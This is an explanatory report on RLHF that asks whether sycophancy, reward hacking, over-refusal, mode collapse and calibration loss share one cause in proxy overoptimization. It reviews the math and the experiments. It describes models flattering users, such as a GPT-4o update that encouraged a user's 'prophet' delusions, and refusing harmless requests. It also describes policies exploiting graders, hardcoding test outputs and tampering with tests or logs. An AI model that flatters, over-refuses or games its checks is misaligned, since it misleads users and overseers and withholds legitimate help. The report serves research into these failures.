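# Do the failures of RLHF share one cause in proxy overoptimization?

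## What is RLHF, and what are the five failures?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring ones. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of three kinds of training that developers now apply after a model has learned to predict text. Models trained with RLHF tend to flatter users, exploit flaws in the scoring, give uniform answers, misjudge their own certainty and refuse harmless requests. Researchers disagree about whether these five failures share one cause, and the disagreement depends on the details of the training procedure.

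### From a pretrained model to a reward

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because the model learned the statistics of language while the user wants help with something. Training directly on what the user wants is rarely possible, because nobody can write down a formula for, say, a funny reply.

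Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes part of the gap by training the model to imitate example answers written by people, but nothing in the training states what makes an answer good. RLHF is an attempt to infer that standard from people's choices between answers. It is also less work for people, since judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one.

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for SFT and ranked model outputs to train the scoring model. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to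 those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The paper cautions that the model learned the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the labelers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values. Even the labelers agreed with one another only about 72% of the time, according to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022).

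The scoring model, or reward model, is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the score. The Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities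 or the loss.

The formula assumes that one score per answer can account for everyone's choices. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways this assumption fails: people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different raters want different things. So the score is a proxy reward, an estimate from limited comparisons of the true reward, which is what the developers would want from an answer if they could measure it directly.

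### Optimizing against the reward

In the last step the SFT model becomes the policy, the model under training, seen as a probability distribution π over answers to each prompt. A frozen copy stays behind as the reference model, π_ref. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from the policy, so it is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023): the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and a policy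 without the penalty can collapse onto single high-reward answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, and the prompt x is left out for brevity. The proof is short. Dividing the objective by −β and rearranging turns it into the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side above, minus log Z, which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the right-hand side itself.

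This formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gave each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. β controls how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while no penalty gives an infinite one, as if the reward were absolute truth.

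Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with these rewards and starting probabilities.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5.2% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 94.6% |

At β = 1, the factors are 1, e ≈ 2.7 and e² ≈ 7.4. The average reward rises from 0.5 to about 1.06, and the three answers become more evenly spread. At β = 0.25, the factors are 1, e⁴ ≈ 55 and e⁸ ≈ 2,981. The average reward reaches 1.94, and almost every answer is C.

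The arithmetic is the same whether C is the best answer or one that the reward model overrates. If C is flattery with an inflated score, the policy at β = 0.25 flatters the user nearly every time. If C is excellent, the answers are nearly always excellent, but a user who asks for ten suggestions gets C about nine times. Flattery and repetition are both familiar complaints about RLHF, but only the flattery involves a mistake in the reward.

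Training only approximates this solution, because computing Z exactly would require summing over every possible text. At each of many steps, the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy slightly toward the better ones. How strongly training optimizes the reward therefore depends on the number of steps as well as on β.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative from Rafailov and colleagues, takes the closed form for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z cancels. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The policy's own probabilities still define an implicit reward, so a bias in the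 comparisons can reach a DPO model too. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum and not throughout training, which they think is why it overfits more easily than PPO.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the model. It draws N answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, so raising N has a similar effect to lowering β. In the example above, best-of-28 would return C about 95% of the time, much like the policy at β = 0.25.

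Since 2024, developers have also made heavy use of rewards from automatic checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program tests whether the final number in a maths answer is right, or whether code passes its tests. This avoids reward-model errors because there is no reward model, but an automatic check is still a proxy reward because it rewards only what it tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several failures of reasoning models, including correctly formatted answers with the wrong result and long reasoning traces that look impressive but compute nothing.

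### Three failures visible in a single answer

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth. In April 2025 a user told GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged it, in a reply that Lambert reproduces. OpenAI withdrew the update responsible, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. The usual test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion, and count how often the answer moves toward the hint. In other tests, researchers argue with the model after its first reply, or present a moral conflict from one party's side and then the other's to see whether the model backs both. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined, according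 to the summary in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026).

Reward hacking is when a policy scores well on the proxy reward in a way the developers did not want. In a common example, the policy learns to pad its answers because the reward model gives long answers higher scores than short correct ones. Lambert mentions a stranger example, in which policies repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training gave those tokens high scores. To detect hacking, researchers need a measure that the policy was not trained on. They use human ratings or a gold reward, which is usually a larger reward model that stands in for the true reward. Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to split the comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, optimize the policy against one, and track its score on the other.

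Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. The standard example dates from 2023, around the release of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. A user asks how to kill a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program, and the model declines to explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert also reproduces a refusal from Claude 2.1 on nearly the same question. Test sets for over-refusal consist of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and testers measure the share that the model refuses. They usually add some harmful requests, because a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

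### Two failures of the whole distribution

Mode collapse is a loss of variety, with probability concentrated on a few answers. It can only be seen across many outputs. Beginning an answer with "Certainly!" is a problem only when a model does it thousands of times, and Lambert counts such stock phrases among the common faults of early chat models. His book also contains what looks like an accidental example. To show how hard it is to say which of two poems is better, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The models come from different companies, yet both titled their poem "The Optimistic Goldfish" and described the fish as "bright and bold". Two poems are weak evidence, and the overlap could come from the pretraining text. Measuring mode collapse properly means drawing many answers to the same prompt and computing their entropy, which falls as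 probability concentrates, or counting repeated phrases.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The confidence can come from the probabilities of its tokens or from what it writes ("I'm fairly sure"). Korbak and colleagues note that larger pretrained models happen to be well calibrated. Calibration loss means that later training has widened the gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. If a model answers 50 questions at 90% confidence and gets 35 (70%) right, and another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 (60%) right, the gaps are 20 points and zero, and the ECE is 10 points. A single confident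 mistake doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since a calibrated model is wrong on a tenth of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to produce the failure deliberately by training one model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, with a reward built around planted wrong answers. The model's calibration moved in the expected direction, but the main differences were not statistically significant, and the reward was much cruder than any used in production.

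The split between single answers and distributions matters because the reward, r(x, y), scores one answer to one prompt at a time. The score can't reflect that the last thousand answers were nearly identical, or that answers stated with 90% confidence have been right 70% of the time. The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on the distribution, and it pulls the trained model toward the reference model, however varied or well calibrated the reference model is.

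### One cause or several?

Still, these failures are often listed together. Lambert lists stock phrases, sycophancy and over-refusal as common signs of over-optimization, in which training raises the proxy reward past the point where answers improve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, classes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. This explanation is attractive because one process, an optimizer finding whatever the reward overrates, would account for both flattery and needless caution. But it could make the shared cause true by definition. If reward hacking covers every way of scoring well without being good, it includes sycophancy regardless of what produced it.

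In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide the problems into those with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. They discuss sycophancy under rater bias, but say it is unclear how much RLHF causes it, since pretrained models are sycophantic too. Korbak and colleagues treat distribution collapse as a separate problem from a wrong reward. Lambert himself says it is an open research question which training errors lead to which failures.

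What a developer should do about these failures depends on their cause. If all five come from optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward, then a more accurate reward model, a larger β or an earlier stop should reduce all of them, and a developer might be able to detect them all by tracking the gap between proxy and gold reward. If the causes are separate, a developer could perfect the reward model and still ship a policy that gives the same poem to everyone who asks for one, and raising β would preserve any flattery that the reference model had already learned.

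## What is proxy overoptimization, and does it explain reward hacking?

Proxy overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task, because an overoptimized policy still earns a higher proxy reward on new prompts. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls overoptimization a problem of measurement rather than generalization. That description fits the policy better than the reward model, which has to score answers increasingly unlike those it learned from.

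### The gold reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the experiment on which most later work builds in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human raters. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and scored the resulting answers with both that proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising with further optimization, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

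One of their prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a very small proxy (12 million parameters), the answer the proxy scored highest out of ten was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. That is slightly higher than the sponge's score, which shows that a gold reward model makes mistakes too. Single prompts are also noisy, and Gao and colleagues see the smooth rise and fall only in averages over many prompts.

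To describe the averages, they measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fit the gold reward R:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

(Gao and colleagues call the coefficients α and β, but this report uses a and b because β already stands for the weight of the KL penalty.) R is the gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. In the best-of-N formula, a is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and b is the rate at which the gain per unit falls as distance grows. If b were 0, the gold reward would rise linearly without limit. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold there, and a is easiest to read as the gain at d = 1.

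The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. That puts the peak at d = a/2b, with a height of a²/4b. Take a = 1 and b = 0.2, values invented for illustration. The peak is then at d = 2.5, where the gold reward is 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N−1)/N, which turns distances into numbers of samples:

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
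| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

On this curve, drawing 60,000 samples gives slightly worse answers than drawing 100. The decline is gentle because KL grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of samples. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point, so it can go well past the peak, which is at log d = a/b − 1 in the formula for reinforcement learning.

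Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still held at N = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it after seeing all the data.

With larger proxies, gold reward made much the same early gains but peaked later and higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of a worked for every proxy size, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. In the invented best-of-N example, cutting b from 0.2 to 0.16 would move the peak from about 1,400 samples to about 47,000 and raise it from 1.25 to 1.56. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policy size had little effect on when the peak came, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost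 the same KL.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. A larger penalty coefficient β made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against distance, so in this set-up raising β had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

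Gao and colleagues deliberately treat the gold model's labels as the truth, so their experiment cannot detect any difference between those labels and what people want. If raters liked flattery and the gold model had learned to reward it, a policy that became more flattering would have improved on both the proxy and gold scores.

### The same curve without a reward model, and with more data

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested for overoptimization in DPO, which trains no separate reward model. They also tested two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which fit the policy to comparisons with different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4 to judge whether the policy's summary was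 better than the one in the dataset.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, but so did a parabola in d, which is the shape of the best-of-N curve. The rise and fall is therefore better established than any exact formula for it.

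Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how weakly the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose the data contain two contradictory judgments, A over B and B over A, and no rater ever saw a third answer, C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so minimizes DPO's loss. That includes a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B, but also one that answers C nearly every time, as long as A and B remain equally likely. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many unrated answers could gain probability this way. In a small artificial environment with a single comparison as training data, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from that data.

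In a follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much additional data would help. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that selection could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data.

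Their theory explains the slow growth. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n random answers is about σ√(2 log n) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even perfect use of them would give an expected gain of at most about σ√(2 log 2M). A KL budget of K nats also limits the gain to σ√(2K), and the smaller of the two limits applies. A developer should therefore increase the KL budget only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

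The trend held when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy enough to reverse a third of them. But plain log M fit some of the data nearly as well. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not reinforcement learning. Their theory also sets a limit on the gain, but it doesn't require the gold reward to fall after reaching that limit.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to produce a fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Choosing the highest-scoring answers then partly selects for lucky noise. Measured from their averages, the expected true reward is

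proxy score × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is real and half is error, so more optimization still yields better answers. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name comes from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which Gao and colleagues use to interpret their curves.

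They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, or bad extrapolation. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn that this holds at any length. The policy then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. On this reading, b measures how badly the proxy extrapolates, which would explain why b shrank as proxies grew. They infer this from the shape of the curves, since the experiment did not vary one kind of error at a time.

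A proxy can also reward something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Long answers, for example, may be better because people with more to say write more, but padding an answer lengthens it without improving it. Gao and colleagues would expect this failure, called causal Goodhart, to look much like noise in their data. They thought the models of 2022 were not capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that are.

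The KL penalty is supposed to contain such errors by keeping the policy near familiar answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can't guarantee this if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t². The reference model then gives an answer overrated by more than a million about once in a trillion tries. A policy that gives such an answer once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. Yet its KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, and users would see almost no change.

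When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, one can make the proxy reward as high and the KL as low as one likes by choosing ever rarer and more overrated answers, so no value of β rules the policy out. With a light-tailed error, whose chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same method requires a KL of about 10 nats, and choosing rarer answers doesn't reduce it.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training finds them. They also didn't find heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. They ran an automated search for strings with very high rewards and calculated what a policy would gain by using the best string 1% of the time. The policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03, and this would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence.

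Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the fall in Gao's gold reward. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. If Gao's proxies were also light-tailed, the assumption that most likely failed is independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates padding makes its largest errors on particular kinds of bad answers. The evidence so far therefore points to systematic error rather than random noise or rare extreme scores.

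### Longer answers as a case of reward hacking

Length is the best-studied example of a systematic error. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human ratings of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). To measure how much of the reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. They then repeated the training, replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy for getting close to a target length.

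| Data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the SFT model, with other language models as judges. On WebGPT, almost the entire gain in reward came from longer answers. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length when training began. On all three datasets, the length formula did about as well as the learned reward.

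The judges may also like long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT, the win rate was 48%, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the policy trained on the length formula. They guess that repetitive padding takes a policy far from the reference model, so the KL penalty pushed the policy to lengthen its answers with description instead. Optimizing for length can help up to a point, as one would expect on the rising part of Gao's curve.

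Singhal and colleagues tested where the length bias comes from by trying to remove it. They first tripled the weight of the KL penalty. This cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the shorter answers lost to those from standard training more often than they won. On RLCD, the same change did not shorten answers. They then balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The WebGPT reward model stopped favouring length, but its accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so before balancing it had apparently learned little except to prefer longer answers. The RLCD reward model still favoured length after balancing.

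People are partly responsible. In Lambert's account, average users prefer longer answers because these seem more thorough and trustworthy, and labelers have similar tastes. He says that in April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. That version gave long, emoji-filled answers and ranked second. The version that Meta released behaved differently and later ranked far lower.

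Still, human taste doesn't explain the size of the effect. All three of Singhal's datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, yet optimization made answers about 25% longer on Stack, more than 50% longer on RLCD and more than twice as long on WebGPT. Overoptimization also isn't limited to length. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

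### Errors that reward models share

If reward models made independent mistakes, averaging several of them would solve much of the problem. Write the score from reward model i as

rᵢ = true reward + s + eᵢ

where s is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is peculiar to one of them. Averaging five models cuts the variance of the independent errors to a fifth. It does nothing to s.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much averaging helps. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. They turned each one into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons was nearly the same. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged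 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given the same 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining scored different ones highest more than half the time. Optimization made the disagreements worse because it moved the policy toward answers on which the training data gave little guidance.

Ensembles of five reward models therefore helped. In best-of-N selection, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the SFT model's 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% with five reward models that shared their pretraining and 90% with five pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning with a single reward model, the judge's score often fell while the training objective kept improving. This decline was rare with separately pretrained ensembles.

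But some habits became more common with every reward model, and with the ensemble. When a helpful assistant was trained with the ensemble, roughly half of its answers were lists, up from about 8% in the human comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because fewer details leave fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores didn't prevent them.

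The data explain some of these shared errors, since raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. They don't explain the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near familiar cases but not far from them, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. So a shared error can come from the raters or from the way similar networks generalize from the same comparisons.

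A gold reward model can miss reward hacking when it is trained on the same comparisons as the proxies it judges. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model trained this way as a judge. They also tried a general language model with written instructions, which had not been trained on those comparisons, and found more hacking with it.

Later designs, such as those reviewed in *UMM-RM* (2025), reduce the compute that ensembles need by giving one network several scoring heads or by averaging the parameters of several reward models. Separate pretraining made Eisenstein's ensembles more diverse, so sharing more of the network probably loses some of the protection.

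### Hacking without a learned reward

None of these errors explains hacking in systems that have no reward model. Long before RLHF was common, an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game learned to collect a high score without finishing the course. Its reward was the game's points, not a model of human preferences. A more recent case is the length formula that Singhal et al. used as a reward. When they removed the KL penalty and so optimized the formula harder, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, about where the SFT model started.

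The same thing now happens with unit tests and other automatic checks. Lambert reports that during training on verifiable tasks and on tasks where models act as agents, models exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the problem. This is an observation about current practice, and he gives no rates. A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program with the expected outputs written into it can pass without computing anything. A model that can edit the tests or the script that runs them can pass without writing a working program.

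An automatic check usually gives a fixed reward for passing, so it can't have the enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues worry about, and they note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. But a policy can still hack a bounded reward, as the formula for the optimal policy in the previous section shows. Suppose the reference model solves a hard programming task honestly 2% of the time, cheats its way past the tests 8% of the time, and fails otherwise. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor relative to failures, so honest and dishonest passes keep their ratio of one to four. With β = 0.1, the policy passes almost every time, and about 80% of its answers are cheats.

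Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a cheat does. Training raises the share of honest solutions from 2% to 20%, but it also replaces failures that the tests catch with cheats that they miss. If a cheat does more than a quarter as much harm as an honest solution does good, the user is worse off than before training. A larger β lowers the number of passes without changing the proportion of them that are honest. Real training only approximates this solution and may favour whichever kind of pass it finds first.

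Reward hacking fits the part of the single-cause claim that attributes failures to optimization against an imperfect proxy. This is partly true by definition, but the experiments also produced results that could have turned out otherwise, such as the rise and fall of the gold reward, its dependence on proxy size, and the errors that remain after averaging. The experiments don't support blaming learned rewards in particular. A more accurate reward model might stop a policy from padding its answers, but it wouldn't stop a policy from editing its own tests.

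## Who says the failures have one cause, and how could the claim be tested?

Of the five failures, reward hacking is the easiest to blame on an imperfect reward, because that cause is almost part of its definition. Some authors also blame an imperfect reward for refusals, flattery and other complaints about RLHF, while others attribute each complaint to its own stage of training. Their texts alone can't settle the disagreement, because the two sides discuss different sets of failures and mean different things by an imperfect reward.

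### The case for one cause

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, trace the complaints to what they call objective mismatch. They borrow the term from a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent first learns to predict how its environment behaves and then plans with those predictions. Training makes the predictions accurate, but the agent needs predictions that lead to good actions, and the two can come apart. (Chaudhari and colleagues applied the same term to pretraining. Lambert and Calandra set that case aside, because developers don't treat the pretraining loss as a direct sign of performance, as they do the reward.)

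In RLHF, what the reward model scores highly, what the policy learns to do, and what developers test in the finished model can differ. Lambert and Calandra argue that nobody has proved that a rising reward means the model is improving, although developers usually treat it as a sign of improvement. They note that reward models often agree with held-out human comparisons only 60–75% of the time.

They list ChatGPT's faults as verbosity, self-doubt, refused questions, repeated phrases and hedging, and call these traits of overoptimization. By their account, the reward model scores phrases that don't help the user, such as safety flags, too highly, and the optimizer exploits the error. This covers over-refusal and reward hacking directly. Repeated phrases are at least related to mode collapse, and elsewhere the authors cite a loss of output diversity as a sign that reward models need improvement.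 Hedging is only loosely connected to calibration, because a model that often writes "I'm not sure" is well calibrated if it is often wrong. Sycophancy is not on the list, though Lambert's later textbook adds it.

Lambert and Calandra wrote a position paper, so the mechanism they propose is an interpretation of known complaints, not an experimental result. They expected DPO to ease the mismatch between reward and policy but also create new problems. Rafailov and colleagues later provided a partial check by finding that DPO overoptimizes too.

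*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Xiaohua Wang and colleagues, offers a more general explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A reward compresses these into one number, so answers that differ in important ways can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one might both earn full marks. The hypothesis attributes reward hacking to three forces. Objective compression creates these blind spots, and optimization amplification pushes the policy into them. Through evaluator–policy co-adaptation, the policy and evaluator adjust to each other, often settling on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

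Wang and colleagues sort the resulting behaviour into four levels and expect policies to move up them as they become more capable:

- At the feature level, the policy exaggerates surface traits such as length, politeness or agreement.
- At the representation level, it fabricates reasoning or takes shortcuts that the evaluator can't distinguish from real work.
- At the evaluator level, it plays on the biases of the model or program that scores it.
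- At the environment level, it tampers with tests, logs or tools.

Sycophancy therefore counts as feature-level reward hacking. Mode collapse, calibration loss and over-refusal do not appear at any of the four levels. The omission of mode collapse follows from how Wang and colleagues define the proxy's error, as the difference between the true and proxy rewards for one answer to one prompt. A policy can repeat itself without any error of that kind. One could say that a score for single answers "compresses away" variety only if the true reward ranked whole distributions of answers.

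Compression also doesn't favour the fabricated proof over the valid one. If both get the same score, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, as with the honest and dishonest passes in the earlier programming example. Wang and colleagues argue that policies drift toward blind spots because high scores are easier to reach there, but that claim is about how training searches and needs separate evidence.

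Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, builds on the hypothesis but denies that compression must lead to hacking, since a single number can rank answers perfectly for a particular task. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, puts the single-cause view into a formula. The alignment gap is the average amount by which the proxy reward of a policy's answers exceeds their true reward. Writing λ = 1/β for optimization pressure, Gaikwad argues that the gap is at least

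c₁λε − c₂σ/√m − c₃S

where ε is the proxy's systematic error, σ the noise in the raters' labels, m the number of labels, S the difference between the training prompts and those that users send, and the c's are positive constants. As λ increases, the first term dominates and the gap widens. Gaikwad derives eighteen "laws" from this, starting with reward hacking and sycophancy. None concerns mode collapse, calibration or over-refusal. (The law called "value collapse" is about reducing many people's values to one reward, not about repetitive outputs.)

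One step in the derivation is useful well beyond the gap. Let f(y) be any measurable feature of an answer, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. For the optimal policy, log π(y) changes with λ at the rate r(y) − E[r], so

dE[f]/dλ = E[f · (r − E[r])] = Cov(f, r)

A small increase in optimization pressure makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers with that behaviour score higher on average than the policy's current answers overall. This is true of correct answers as well as flattery and refusals.

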